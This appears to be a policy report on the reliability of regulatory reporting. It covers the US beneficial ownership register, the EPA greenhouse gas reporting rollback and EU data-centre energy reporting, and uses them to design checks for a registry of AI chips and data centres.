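In the preamble to the final rule, FinCEN justifies its plan to delete the records on grounds of "privacy, information security, and the trust of the public". The argument has some force, since a thief who broke into the database could steal the identity details of millions of people, which no longer have to be reported. The blogger davidlopezkurtz, in *Shall Be Maintained*, objects that these are policy reasons and that FinCEN cites no legal power to delete the records. The plan appears only in the preamble, not in the regulation itself.

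Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026. They argue that Congress never authorised an exemption for all US companies and that the deletion conflicts with federal record-keeping rules, according to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* (2026). They asked the court to set aside both rules and to stop the deletion while the case proceeds. It was unclear whether FinCEN had already begun the deletion, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026).

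A later government can reverse an exemption but cannot recover deleted records. If a court restored the duty after the deletion, the companies that had filed would have to file again, at a cost of up to another $10 billion on the average used above. If FinCEN instead locked the records away until the courts had ruled, companies would avoid that cost and the privacy risk would still be reduced.

The records are going out of date anyway, because US companies have not had to update them since March 2025. If 5% of companies changed owners each year (an invented rate), about 10% of the entries would be out of date by March 2027. The old entries would still show who owned a company in 2024, which may be what someone investigating a 2024 payment needs.

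### Greenhouse gas reports: two postponements

EPA's proposal of 16 September 2025 would permanently end reporting for 46 of the 47 source categories. In the remaining category, oil and gas, it would end reporting for local gas distributors and suspend it until 2034 for the other nine segments.

EPA proposed to move the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions from 31 March to 10 June 2026, so that it could decide on the rule first. In February 2026 EPA moved the deadline to 30 October instead, and said it expected to finish the rule by July. It did not finish by then, and on 14 October it postponed the deadline again, to 10 March 2027, according to National Law Review (2026). EPA said it needed more time to consider over 50,000 comments and that its reporting software would not be ready.

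This time EPA did not ask for comments first. On 22 October the Environmental Defense Fund and the Environmental Integrity Project challenged the postponement in a federal appeals court. The EPA administrator, Lee Zeldin, reportedly said in October that the agency had not settled even the preliminary scope of a final rule. The duty to report therefore still exists, but EPA has not yet received a full set of reports for 2025.

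### Whether EPA had the power to ask

In 2008 Congress gave EPA $3.5 million to develop a greenhouse gas reporting rule, but EPA based the rule on section 114 of the Clean Air Act, a general power to demand information. Attorneys general from 23 states (2025) argue that this power covers only certain purposes, such as writing emission standards or checking compliance with them. They say EPA had traditionally used it for specific requests, often for a set period, and not for open-ended reporting from whole sectors.

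The wording of section 114 gives the programme's defenders some support. It lets EPA require reports for "carrying out any provision" of the act, with an exception for vehicle makers, and since 1990 it has let EPA require them on a "continuous basis". The section therefore does not rule out a reporting duty simply because it has no end date. The dispute is over whether the figures serve a purpose in the act.

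The methane reports from oil and gas companies have a firmer legal basis, because Congress required them in a 2022 law. A 2025 law postponed that requirement until 2034, so EPA proposed suspending the reports rather than abolishing them.

A specific law doesn't guarantee that a reporting duty will last, either. The Corporate Transparency Act spelled out the duty to report company owners, but it also gave the Treasury broad power to grant exemptions. A registry would probably last longer if a law specified who must report and what data they must provide, and allowed only narrow exemptions, though Congress could still repeal the law.

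The attorneys general also object to the cost and say later rules on power plant emissions barely used the data. EPA puts the total cost at more than $1.5 billion. Over the 15 reporting years from 2010 to 2024, that is about $100 million a year, or roughly $12,000 a year for each of the 8,200 or so sites and suppliers that report.

That measure of usefulness leaves out other users. Some businesses asked EPA to keep all or part of the programme because the reports help them comply with foreign governments' rules and show customers that US products have low emissions. Senators from both parties, Kevin Cramer of North Dakota and Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island, asked EPA to withdraw the proposal, partly because of its effect on investment in carbon capture. The Treasury had tied the tax credit for storing carbon dioxide underground to these reports. The attorneys general, including North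 Dakota's, reply that the storage could be verified under existing industry standards instead.

### What an interruption does to the figures

EPA compares each site's figures with the year before, and a missing year weakens that check. Without reports for 2025, EPA would have to compare 2026 with 2024. If a site's emissions typically change by 10% a year, and each year's change is independent of the last, they typically change by about 14% over two years, so an error has to be larger to stand out. The loss would be greater for oil and gas, because 2025 was to be the first full year under the revised methane rules.

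Late reports can also let errors carry over from one year to the next. The deadline for 2026 emissions is still 31 March 2027, three weeks after the new deadline for 2025 emissions. In a normal year EPA begins sending queries in May, so a company can correct a faulty formula before it prepares the next report. Under the present dates, it could file the same mistake twice before EPA had questioned the first report. EPA would also have two years of reports to check at once, after losing nearly a quarter of its total workforce since January 2025.

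People may also forget how to report, or leave their jobs. Researchers do not seem to have measured how fast this happens among filers, but EPA's reporting software gives some indication of how fast it happens at the regulator. EPA had run the software every year since the programme began, but could not have it ready for 30 October 2026, 17 months after the previous deadline. This may be partly because EPA did not know which reports it would still require.

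Doubt about the future of a rule also weakens it while it is in force. Suppose a company would spend $7,650 on its report, the programme's average, and would face a $49,500 penalty if caught not filing. If it puts the chance of being caught at 25%, the expected penalty is about $12,400, so it files. If it also thinks there is a 50% chance that EPA will drop the programme and its pending cases, the expected penalty falls to about $6,200, which is less than the cost of the report, so it has a reason to wait. A repeal would not necessarily cancel penalties for reports that were already due, but a company may take the chance that nobody will pursue them.

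Companies benefited from delaying their filings to the ownership register. A US company that filed early in 2024 paid for a report that FinCEN now plans to delete, while one that waited until December never had to file. If a court or Congress restored the duty, many companies would probably wait again.

### What states can replace

Some states run their own greenhouse gas reporting programmes, but many of these borrow from the federal rules. National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026) describes how vulnerable each programme is to changes in those rules.

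| States | Link to the federal rules | Effect of a federal repeal |
|---|---|---|
| California | Adopts versions with fixed dates | Protected |
| Colorado, New York, Oregon, Washington | Have clauses that shield them from federal changes | Protected |
| New Jersey | Adopts federal methods for gas utilities without fixing a version | Provisions could become obsolete |
| Maryland, Massachusetts, Minnesota | Similar references | Similar risk |
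| Maine, Hawaii | Point to the federal rules as guidance | Guidance could go out of date |

A state can therefore protect its registry with little effort by naming the version of the federal rules that it adopts. It may still depend on federal software. Colorado had collected its reports through EPA's system, and when that system was not ready, the state made its own workbooks and form and kept its October deadline.

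Some states now require more reporting than before. Washington will lower its reporting threshold for electric power entities from 10,000 tonnes of emissions to zero, starting with 2027. New York has created a reporting programme, partly to guard against the federal rollback, but will not enforce its first deadline, in June 2027, until the end of that year. Fuel and petrochemical manufacturers have sued, arguing that the federal Clean Air Act overrides the programme.

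The table includes none of the 23 states whose attorneys general backed the federal repeal. Those 23 include Texas, Louisiana, West Virginia and Wyoming, which produce much of the country's oil, gas and coal. If the states in the table accounted for a quarter of the emissions that companies now report, and required every site to keep reporting, coverage of US emissions would fall from the roughly 85% that EPA originally estimated to about 21%.

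California's new law on corporate emissions is broader because it covers whole companies, not single sites. By 10 November 2026, large companies had to report both their direct emissions and those from producing the energy they buy. These figures cannot simply be added to site reports, because a power station's emissions would count once for its owner and again for each customer that reports the electricity it used. A company-wide total also does not show which plant emitted what.

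States have done less to replace the ownership register. Some may have their own ownership reporting rules, according to Aschettino, but an owner could avoid a state's register by setting up the company in another state, a weakness the narrowed federal register shares.

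## What the EU's compulsory reporting by data centres collected

While the US was withdrawing reporting duties, the EU introduced one for data centres. The Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in September 2023, requires owners and operators to report on any data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power (the rated electrical power of its computing equipment). In the first round, 770 centres reported, about 35% of the number the European Commission's consultants estimated existed.

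### What operators report

A 2024 regulation lists 24 indicators that data centres must report. Eighteen describe the building and the resources it uses, such as installed IT power, floor area, energy, water and reused heat. Two measure the capacity of the servers and storage equipment, and four measure data traffic. None of them counts chips. Operators send the figures to a national system, or straight to the European database if their country has no system. The first reports covered 2023 and were due by 15 September 2024. Later reports are due by 15 May each year.

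The directive also requires operators to publish much of this information unless it is a trade secret. Operators say it is a trade secret, according to the Green Web Foundation's *What we've learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe*. They must still send it to the database, which publishes only totals and averages. In the first reporting round, they could leave out eleven indicators, including total energy and water use, if they gave a reason. Data centres used only for defence or civil protection are exempt.

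### Who reported

The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) counts the reports that had arrived by 20 June 2025, nine months after the deadline.

| Country | Estimated data centres | Reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
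| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Other 20 countries | 718 | 127 | 18% |
| EU | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

The count includes nothing from Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Romania, Slovakia or Slovenia, although Estonia had sent ranges instead of exact figures for three centres. These six countries account for 173 of the 1,429 missing centres, and more than half are in the seven countries named in the table. Germany supplied 44% of the reports, and the reporting rate for the rest of the EU was 25%.

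### How many should have reported

No country could tell the consultants how many data centres it had. They started from Data Center Map, an online directory where operators submit their own entries, and adjusted its figures with help from industry associations and other sources. The resulting counts are uncertain even for Germany, which has 456 centres in the study's main table and 529 in an example elsewhere in the study.

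The estimate could be too high, because no source shows how many of the 2,199 centres reach 500 kilowatts. Some of the 770 that reported were also not required to under EU law, partly because Germany's own law starts at 300 kilowatts. One table in the study lists 608 reporting centres above 500 kilowatts, while the size classes in another add up to 597. If a third of the 2,199 were too small to have to report, the response rate would be 608 out of 1,466, or 41%.

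The estimate could also be too low, since a company that runs servers only for itself has little reason to advertise in a directory. If the directory and the other sources had missed 1,000 large centres, the rate would be 608 out of 3,199, or 19%. *Data centres* (Fabbri, 2026) gives a later count of almost 2,800 centres in the EU, though some of the increase is probably due to new construction.

The Commission gave the consultants anonymised data, so they could not match reports to centres in the directory and instead divided one total by the other. The number of reports can also understate the number of centres covered. According to the Uptime Institute, an industry body that certifies data centres, one operator combined nine centres into a single report.

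The second and third reports were due in May 2025 and May 2026, and the European Commission publishes aggregated results on an online dashboard. Because the sector is growing, a steady number of reports would suggest a falling response rate. If 770 centres reported again, out of Fabbri's figure of 2,800, the response rate would be about 28%.

### Complete answers and correct ones

Most of the centres that reported answered most of the questions. The consultants counted an answer as valid unless it was blank or an impossible zero.

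| Indicator | Valid answers |
|---|---|
| Computer room floor area | 98.8% |
| Total energy use | 96.9% |
| Installed IT power | 93.9% |
| Water use | 90.6% |
| Energy from backup generators | 78.1% |
| Temperature of waste heat | 73.2% |

Because a valid answer can still be wrong, the consultants checked whether each centre's figures were consistent with one another, and nearly all were. In 99% of cases, for example, total energy use was at least as large as the energy used by IT equipment. Some checks were very lenient. One required only that a centre's yearly energy use in kilowatt-hours be no smaller than its installed power in kilowatts, which a centre could meet by running at full power for a single hour. Even so, 2.8% of the answers failed this check.

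A harder test uses full-load hours, a year's energy use divided by installed power. The result cannot sensibly exceed the 8,760 hours in a year, and a figure below 50 would mean the centre was almost unused. Only 68.7% of centres passed. The consultants also checked power usage effectiveness (PUE), a centre's total energy use divided by the energy used by its IT equipment. A PUE of 1.5 means cooling and other overheads use half as much energy as the computers. About 86% of centres had a plausible PUE.

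The study reports that 76.8% of centres were reliable overall. This cannot be the share that passed every test, because a smaller share passed the test of full-load hours.

A single mistake in units can also distort the results for the whole EU. One table gives an average installed IT power of 17 megawatts, which implies a total of over 12,000 megawatts for the roughly 720 centres that gave a figure. The study's total is 3,739 megawatts. One 9-megawatt centre that entered watts instead of kilowatts would explain nearly all of the difference. If that centre used 43 million kilowatt-hours a year, it would pass the lenient check, because 43 million is more than the 9 million it entered for power. It would fail a check on full-load hours, which would come to only about five a year.

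The total may still contain errors. French centres reported 1,311 megawatts, more than any other country, but used only 1.8 gigawatt-hours per megawatt, compared with an average of 4.8 elsewhere. At that average, their reported energy use would correspond to about 500 megawatts, and the EU total would be about 800 megawatts lower. Some French centres may have been new and half empty, some may have reported their capacity but not their energy use, or a few large entries may be wrong.

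The Commission's portal had no automatic checks, although some national portals did. In the US greenhouse gas programme, reporters would have seen a warning about many figures of this kind. The EU's consultants recommended adding such warnings.

### Why so few reported

The consultants blamed some of the gap on governments. EU countries had to write the directive into national law and build or adopt a reporting system, and Ireland struggled to set one up. Germany and the Netherlands sent their data late, though Germany still had the highest response rate.

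Companies also risked little by not reporting. The Green Web Foundation knew of no consequences for it. The consultants found that some national schemes include penalties, but there is no complete register of operators to show who should pay them. Not reporting also saved staff time. In a small survey of operators that had reported, about 40% said the work took less than two hours, and about 40% said it took more than eight.

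The portal may have discouraged some operators from reporting. At a workshop, 75% of the 71 people who answered rated the scheme difficult or fairly difficult. Operators also complained that the definitions were unclear, for instance on whether a centre's floor area includes a roof with cooling equipment on it.

Confidentiality was another obstacle. According to the Uptime Institute, at least two very large technology companies told the owners of buildings where they were the only tenant to keep all reporting data confidential. The Commission promised to keep figures for individual centres secret, but the Netherlands passed a law that made them public and posted all its 2024 forms online. Operators feared that other countries would do the same.

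Publication also allowed the Uptime Institute to read the Dutch forms and find that Microsoft and Google had submitted incomplete or incorrect ones for centres they owned. Outsiders could not have discovered this from the database's totals. The Institute nevertheless recommends keeping the forms confidential or removing the operators' names. Its members include data centre operators, so it has a reason to stress their concerns.

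### When the building's operator does not own the servers

In a colocation centre, one company provides the building, power and cooling, and its tenants install their own servers. Colocation centres made up 54% of the data centres that reported. The law requires the building's operator to collect and report the tenants' server capacity and data traffic. According to the Uptime Institute, some tenants refused to supply these figures because they had no legal duty to, and some would not accept a contract clause requiring it.

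Even if a tenant reports its server capacity, the operator cannot check the figure. Tenants had no standard method for calculating it, and the measure used for ordinary processors is not comparable with the one for graphics processors, which do much AI work. The database nevertheless recorded a single capacity figure for the whole centre, and adding the two measures together does not give a meaningful total.

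This explains blank or meaningless answers better than it explains missing reports. The building's operator pays the electricity bill and knows the floor area, so it could report most of the other indicators without its tenants. A breakdown of German centres also supports this, but only weakly, because it leaves 105 of the 335 German reports unclassified. About 49% of colocation centres reported, compared with 21% of co-hosting centres, where the operator owns the servers and rents out their use.

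The Uptime Institute proposes that tenants report their server capacity and data traffic directly to the database. It suggests a threshold of 200 or 250 kilowatts of rated power, because equipment typically draws only 40% to 60% of its rating. The companies that have the information would then have to report it, but the authorities would also have to find the tenants, who are harder to identify from outside than buildings are.

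### What share of capacity the database holds

A regulator cares more about the share of computing capacity in the database than about the share of buildings. Several estimates of total capacity or energy use exist, but none measures quite the same thing as the database.

| What the reports add up to | Outside estimate | Ratio | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 gigawatts of IT power | 12 gigawatts in the EU, 2025 | 31% | Two years later; may include power for cooling |
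| 3.7 gigawatts of IT power | 10.5 gigawatts in Europe, 2023 | 35% | Includes countries outside the EU; colocation only |
| 14.1 terawatt-hours of energy | 57.9 terawatt-hours in the EU, 2024 | 24% | One year later; includes centres too small to report |

Energy Connects' *EU sets energy standards for data centres amid soaring power demand* gives the figure of 12 gigawatts. Enlit's *Europe's data centres industry on brink of unprecedented expansion* attributes the 10.5 gigawatts to the European Data Centre Association, whose data cover only colocation, as the bank MUFG (2026) notes. The resulting 35% matches the response rate by number of centres only by coincidence, since the association's figure leaves out centres that companies run for themselves, which the database includes, and counts countries that the database does not.

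These differences could change the 12-gigawatt comparison substantially. The association's figure grew by 40% between 2023 and 2025. If EU capacity grew as fast, it was about 8.6 gigawatts in 2023. If those 8.6 gigawatts include cooling and other overheads, dividing by the average reported PUE of 1.36 leaves 6.3 gigawatts of IT power, of which the database would hold 59%. If neither adjustment applies and the French figure is 800 megawatts too high, the database holds only 24% of the 12 gigawatts.

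Energy is probably a better basis for comparison, because operators pay for electricity by the meter. The estimate of 57.9 terawatt-hours comes from *EED Aligned Data Centre Footprint EU-27 countries, 2024*. If it is right, the database covers a smaller share of the energy than of the centres, so the missing centres may be larger on average than those that reported. In Minnesota, by contrast, the factories that broke the toxic release rules tended to be small. Larger missing centres would fit the reports of large technology companies demanding confidentiality, but energy used by small centres that appear in no directory could also explain the gap.

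### Labels and performance standards

The EU is already planning to base rules on these reports. The European Commission (2025) expected to publish a package of measures in early 2026. When it published the package in June, it announced that it would develop minimum energy performance standards for new and existing data centres, with an assessment of whether they are needed due by 2027. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology trade association, had argued that such standards would be premature without reliable data from several rounds of reporting. Operators that do not report therefore strengthen the industry's case against regulating them.

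The package also includes a public label that grades each centre from A to G on PUE and water use. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) reports that a revised draft of 2 July 2026 still needed approval from EU governments and the European Parliament. The database would generate the first labels by 15 August 2027 from the operators' own figures. Operators of small centres and those under construction could choose to get a label.

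Labels would give operators a new reason to misreport their figures, since lenders and public buyers may use the labels. In the draft, class C covers a PUE above 1.25 and up to 1.35, and class D goes up to 1.5. A centre that uses 13.6 gigawatt-hours in total, including 10 for IT equipment, has a PUE of 1.36 and belongs in class D. If it overstates its IT use by 1%, reporting 10.1 gigawatt-hours, its PUE falls to just under 1.35 and it moves up to class C. If operators do this, their reported PUEs should cluster just below each boundary, like the Chinese air pollution readings.

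Changes to the definitions will make the new figures harder to compare with the old ones. Under the July draft, operators would measure IT energy at the server rack, closer to the equipment than before, and could subtract energy used to make waste heat hot enough for reuse. A centre's PUE could therefore change even if it runs exactly as before.

According to the law firm Philip Lee, an earlier draft from March already assumed that governments would verify the reports, and it kept old labels valid where a government had not finished verifying. It also kept every figure for an individual centre confidential unless it appeared on the label, so researchers could see a centre's grade but not all the numbers behind it. The July draft postpones the decision on independent checks. The Commission must review the rules by the end of 2028, and it may then consider requiring certification or audits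 of some of the reported data.

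## What the evidence implies for a registry of AI chips and data centres

A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip and where it is, unlike the EU's data-centre reports. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version in which owners and data-centre operators register their chips with a regulator, and every sale updates the entry. It also describes a registry of data centres, perhaps covering every site that draws more than 1 megawatt, including sites without AI chips, because they could install them later. That would cover thousands or tens of thousands of sites.

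Convergence Analysis, a research group, proposed in 2024 that the US Commerce Department should register high-end AI chips and require companies to report transfers. The US restricts sales of these chips to China, and a record of each transfer would make smuggling easier to trace. It would also show how much computing power each large organisation controls. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry as part of a system that could halt the training of AI models above a set size.

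Existing AI rules depend on the figures companies report about their own computing. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU, the US and the UK have not set up an independent way to check those figures.

### What the 2026 US bills would collect

Two bills would require large data centres in the US to report. Senator Mark Warner introduced S.5054 in July (King & Spalding, *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, 2026). Representative Don Beyer introduced H.R. 9183 in June, and its Senate version is S.4727 (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026).

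| | S.5054 | H.R. 9183 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Data centres with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more | AI data centres above 50 megawatts, including connected groups of facilities |
| What they report | Water, electricity, backup power, greenhouse gases and some land use | The "full range of environmental impacts" |
| Penalty | Up to $50,000 a day for negligence and $100,000 a day for knowing failures | No amount set, and none until a report is six months late |
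| Main gap | Names no federal body to collect the penalties | Provides no new money |

Neither bill asks for a chip count. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a site with 5,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used AI chip, needs about 6 megawatts. At that rate, a site could run about 21,000 H100s before it reached the 25-megawatt threshold and about 42,000 before it reached the 50-megawatt one. A company with 5,000 chips at each of 20 sites would own 100,000 and might report none of them, unless the sites counted as a "connected group" under H.R. 9183. Sites below the thresholds could also do more computing as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips do 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year, so a 25-megawatt site could do about 2.6 times as much after two years.

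S.5054 would cancel confidentiality clauses that prevent companies from reporting, which would remove one of the obstacles the EU faced. A third bill, the Data Center Transparency Act, would make EPA and the Energy Information Administration publish national totals for data centres' water and energy use, according to KSL's *Utah senator proposes bills on data center transparency*. These totals would not help a regulator check individual sites.

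The November 2026 elections improved the bills' prospects, but Congress had passed none of the three by early December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an exit poll cited in Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026), 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. But bills lapse when the old Congress ends in January, so the sponsors would have to introduce them again. Most bills also need 60 votes to get through the Senate, more than the Democrats' 56 seats.

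The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad, but it would not cover chips that stay in the US. Congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

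### Who should report what

In the EU, data centre operators had to report their tenants' server capacity, but some tenants refused to disclose it. A chip registry could avoid this problem by asking each company only for information it already has.

| Who reports | What they report | Outside record to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Serial number, buyer and date of each sale | Chip factories' output, audited accounts |
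| Chip owner | Location and status of each chip | Makers' sales records |
| Building operator | Tenants, installed IT power and peak electricity use | Electricity company's meter |
| Cloud provider | Large customers and how many chips they rent | Customers' payments |

The reporting threshold for owners should apply to the total number of chips a company controls, not the number at each site. A larger reporting unit raises coverage, as EPA estimated for oil basins.

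A US export rule of November 2026 already counts linked data centres together. Exporters need a licence to supply chips to data centres that will give companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit for linked data centres combined equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Because the limit is in units of computing performance, it doesn't loosen as chips improve.

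A company could still divide its chips among several subsidiaries, so the regulator has to know who controls each owner. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the November rule requires data centres and exporters to check who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. The UK's experience suggests that such checks will catch careless companies more often than those that hide behind a nominee.

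### A first inventory from sales records

Chip makers are a better source for the opening count than chip owners, because their sales records also support their accounts and tax returns. If owners supplied the count, one that wanted to hide chips could leave them out at the start, and its later reports would all be consistent with the false one. The EU made a similar mistake when it let firms supply the baselines that determined their free allowances. Nvidia and AMD had over 95% of the market for high-end AI chips, according to Convergence Analysis, so the regulator could start with two or three companies.

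Sales records have gaps too, because most of the other designers of AI chips rent out access to their chips instead of selling them. With no buyer to contradict the company's figures, the regulator would need records from the factories that made the chips. Scher and Thiergart say that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. A factory's records show how many chips it shipped, but some chips fail testing later, so its count would not exactly match the company's.

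Chip makers also sell to server assemblers and distributors, so the first buyer may not be the company that uses the chip. The US has made American companies report transfers of military goods, but Convergence Analysis found no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between them. It suggests threatening companies that refuse with exclusion from US supply chains, and expects allies to object.

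Export licences cannot replace sales records. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues. An inventory based on licences would have overcounted the chips in China by that number.

### Balancing the chips

Once the regulator knows how many chips a company has bought, it can apply the mass-balance check that works for coal:

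chips sold = installed + in storage + resold + scrapped + unexplained

Suppose makers' records show that they sold a cloud company 120,000 chips over three years.

| Item | Chips | How the regulator can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Sold to the company | 120,000 | Makers' sales records |
| Installed | 96,000 | Inspection |
| In storage | 9,000 | Inspection |
| Resold | 8,000 | Buyers' entries in the registry |
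| Scrapped | 3,000 | Recyclers' records |
| Unexplained | 4,000 | Questions to the company |

If the buyers have registered only 6,500 of the 8,000 resold chips, the other 1,500 also need explaining, which makes 5,500.

Unlike a pile of coal, chips can be counted exactly, so an honest company's unexplained line should be close to zero after clerks correct their mistakes. Delivery time can still cause a gap. If a maker ships 10,000 chips a month and delivery takes two weeks, about 5,000 are in transit at any moment, and a count on 31 December will miss them.

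Matching serial numbers is a stricter check than matching totals. A company that smuggled 2,000 chips abroad and replaced them with 2,000 unregistered ones would have the right total but the wrong serial numbers. The number of scrapped chips is the easiest figure to falsify, because inspectors cannot ask to see a chip that the company says it destroyed. The regulator could require owners to keep scrapped chips until an auditor has recorded them.

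The same calculation works for a whole country if imports are counted as sales and exports as resales. Sales between registered owners cancel out. If makers had supplied 10 million chips and owners could account for 8.5 million, 15% would be unaccounted for. That 15% would include smuggled chips, chips held by unregistered owners and chips missing because of poor records, without distinguishing between them. Even so, emissions regulators have no comparable count of the true total.

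### Finding the owners who do not file

EU governments had no complete list of the data centres that should have reported, but a chip regulator could start by writing to every buyer in the chip makers' records that has not registered. The letter should be enough to get those that did not know about the requirement to register. A buyer that has already sold its chips must name the new owner, and the regulator then asks that owner the same question. The regulator cannot trace the chips further if a company has dissolved or kept no records, which will happen most often with chips sold before the registry began.

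Lists of electricity customers and building permits can reveal sites that are missing from chip sales records. Malaysia, for example, had approved 117 data-centre projects by November 2026, of which 55 were operating, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Electricity use alone can't identify a data centre, because 5,000 H100s need 6 megawatts, which is about as much as 5,500 US homes use, and many factories use the same amount.

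Random visits to unregistered sites with a power supply above, say, 5 megawatts would show roughly how many of them hold AI chips, just as random visits to factories can show how many should have filed a report. Smaller sites would need a separate sample.

### Counting chips on site

The regulator should assign auditors at random, pay them from a central fund and have a second auditor recheck a share of their work. In Gujarat, this combination cut false pollution readings by about 80%. Chips are easier to recheck than smoke, because the second auditor can look for the same serial number in the same rack a week later. But owners can move chips, so the second visit must be unannounced.

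An auditor can check a site's declaration by inspecting a random sample of its chips. Suppose a site declares 50,000 chips and 1,000 of them, or 2%, are missing. If the auditor picks 150 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will be missing. If only 100 chips are missing from the site, the chance falls to about 26%. The auditor must choose the serial numbers, because a company that chose them would offer only chips it still had.

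The Chip Security Act does not clearly require visits of this kind. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal background, quotes the text that a House committee passed in March 2026, which lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one of several acceptable methods. Rehman points out that a company that knows the audit date can move chips before the auditors arrive. A company could also borrow chips for the day, so auditors should visit all of an owner's sites at once or record serial numbers at each.

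The act as drafted would also accept statements by the companies themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). A signed statement adds little to a registry that companies already fill in. In a third method, the chip exchanges signals with servers in known places, and the response time shows roughly where the chip is. The US semiconductor industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could meet them.

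Location signals are reliable only if nobody can pass one chip off as another. Scher and Thiergart consider ordinary serial numbers too easy to fake and would rely on a secret key inside each chip. The H100 has such a key, but they could not tell whether it would withstand an expert with physical access. Nvidia announced in late November that cloud companies outside the US must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for US government audits. That would give the regulator a record that the chips' owner did not write, although Nvidia has an interest in not finding that its customers broke the rules.

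### Balancing the power

Electricity use offers a check that does not depend on serial numbers. Suppose a site declares 50,000 chips that each draw 1.2 kilowatts, including their share of the server, and that cooling and other overheads add 20%. The site's peak demand should be

50,000 × 1.2 kW × 1.2 = 72 megawatts

If the electricity company's meter shows a peak of 95 megawatts, 23 megawatts are unexplained. Each chip uses 1.44 kilowatts, including overheads, so the gap is equivalent to about 16,000 undeclared chips.

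However, the gap may not come from undeclared AI chips. Ordinary servers drawing 19 megawatts would account for all of it. Overheads also vary with the weather. If cooling raised them to 35% on the hottest day of the year, the declared chips alone would need 81 megawatts, leaving 14 megawatts unexplained, or about 8,600 chips.

A peak of exactly 72 megawatts does not clear the site either.

| What the site really holds | Peak | Result of the check |
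|---|---|---|
| The 50,000 declared chips at full power | 72 MW | Passes, correctly |
| 62,500 chips that never exceed 80% of full power | 72 MW | Passes, with 12,500 undeclared chips |
| The 50,000 declared chips and 19 MW of ordinary servers | 95 MW | Suggests 16,000 undeclared chips that do not exist |
| 28,000 chips, after 22,000 have gone abroad | 40 MW | Suggests 22,000 chips are idle or missing |

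Idle chips are hard to detect because they use little power, or none if they are switched off. If an idle chip drew a tenth of its full power, 10,000 undeclared idle chips would add only 1.4 megawatts, or 2%, to the peak. In the last row, the company could claim that the other 22,000 chips were waiting for customers, and an inspector would have to visit to check.

A test can remove some of this uncertainty. The inspector asks the operator to run every declared chip at full power for an hour and then stop them all, and reads the meter in each state. The difference between the readings, divided by the number of chips, gives the real power per chip, including overheads. The second reading gives the power drawn by other equipment. The test will not detect chips that the operator has switched off.

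Malaysia plans to collect both kinds of data by requiring data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of chips they import. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* warns that variation in chips' power use and the lack of physical audits could undermine the plan. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings wrongly suggest that a site is training AI models, so a regulator would not know how many honest sites it would wrongly suspect.

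S.5054 would provide much of the data for the power side of this balance, including electricity use, overheads and whether a site generates its own power. On-site generation matters because a site with its own gas turbines can draw 95 megawatts while the electricity company's meter shows 72. But the bill covers yearly electricity use, which does not reveal peak power, and without chip counts there would be nothing to compare the power data with.

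### Penalties that smugglers would notice

The maximum penalty in S.5054, $100,000 a day, comes to $36.5 million a year. That is far more than any honest company would save by not filing, so even a modest chance of detection should make it report. H.R. 9183 is weaker because an operator could file five months late every year without risking a fine, much as UK companies can wait for a warning letter.

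Smuggling may be much more profitable than skipping paperwork. Suppose a dealer makes $10,000 on each of 4,000 diverted chips, or $40 million, and has a 20% chance of being caught. To outweigh the profit on average, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million, which a company created for a single deal could not pay.

A government could forbid makers to sell chips to any company whose chip records don't balance, or to provide it with software updates and repairs, without having to collect a fine. A large cloud company needs each new generation of chips, so this would cost it more than most fines. Foreign owners of UK land register for a similar reason, because they otherwise cannot easily sell. The US can already restrict supplies by putting a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Losing supplies would not deter a shell company that never meant to buy again, so makers should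 also have to check who is behind a new customer.

### A duty that is hard to suspend

The US has already dropped one reporting requirement for AI computing. A 2023 executive order required cloud providers with very large computing clusters to report them, but the next president revoked it in January 2025. The Commerce Department never enforced another rule issued that month, on the export of AI chips, and rescinded it in November 2026.

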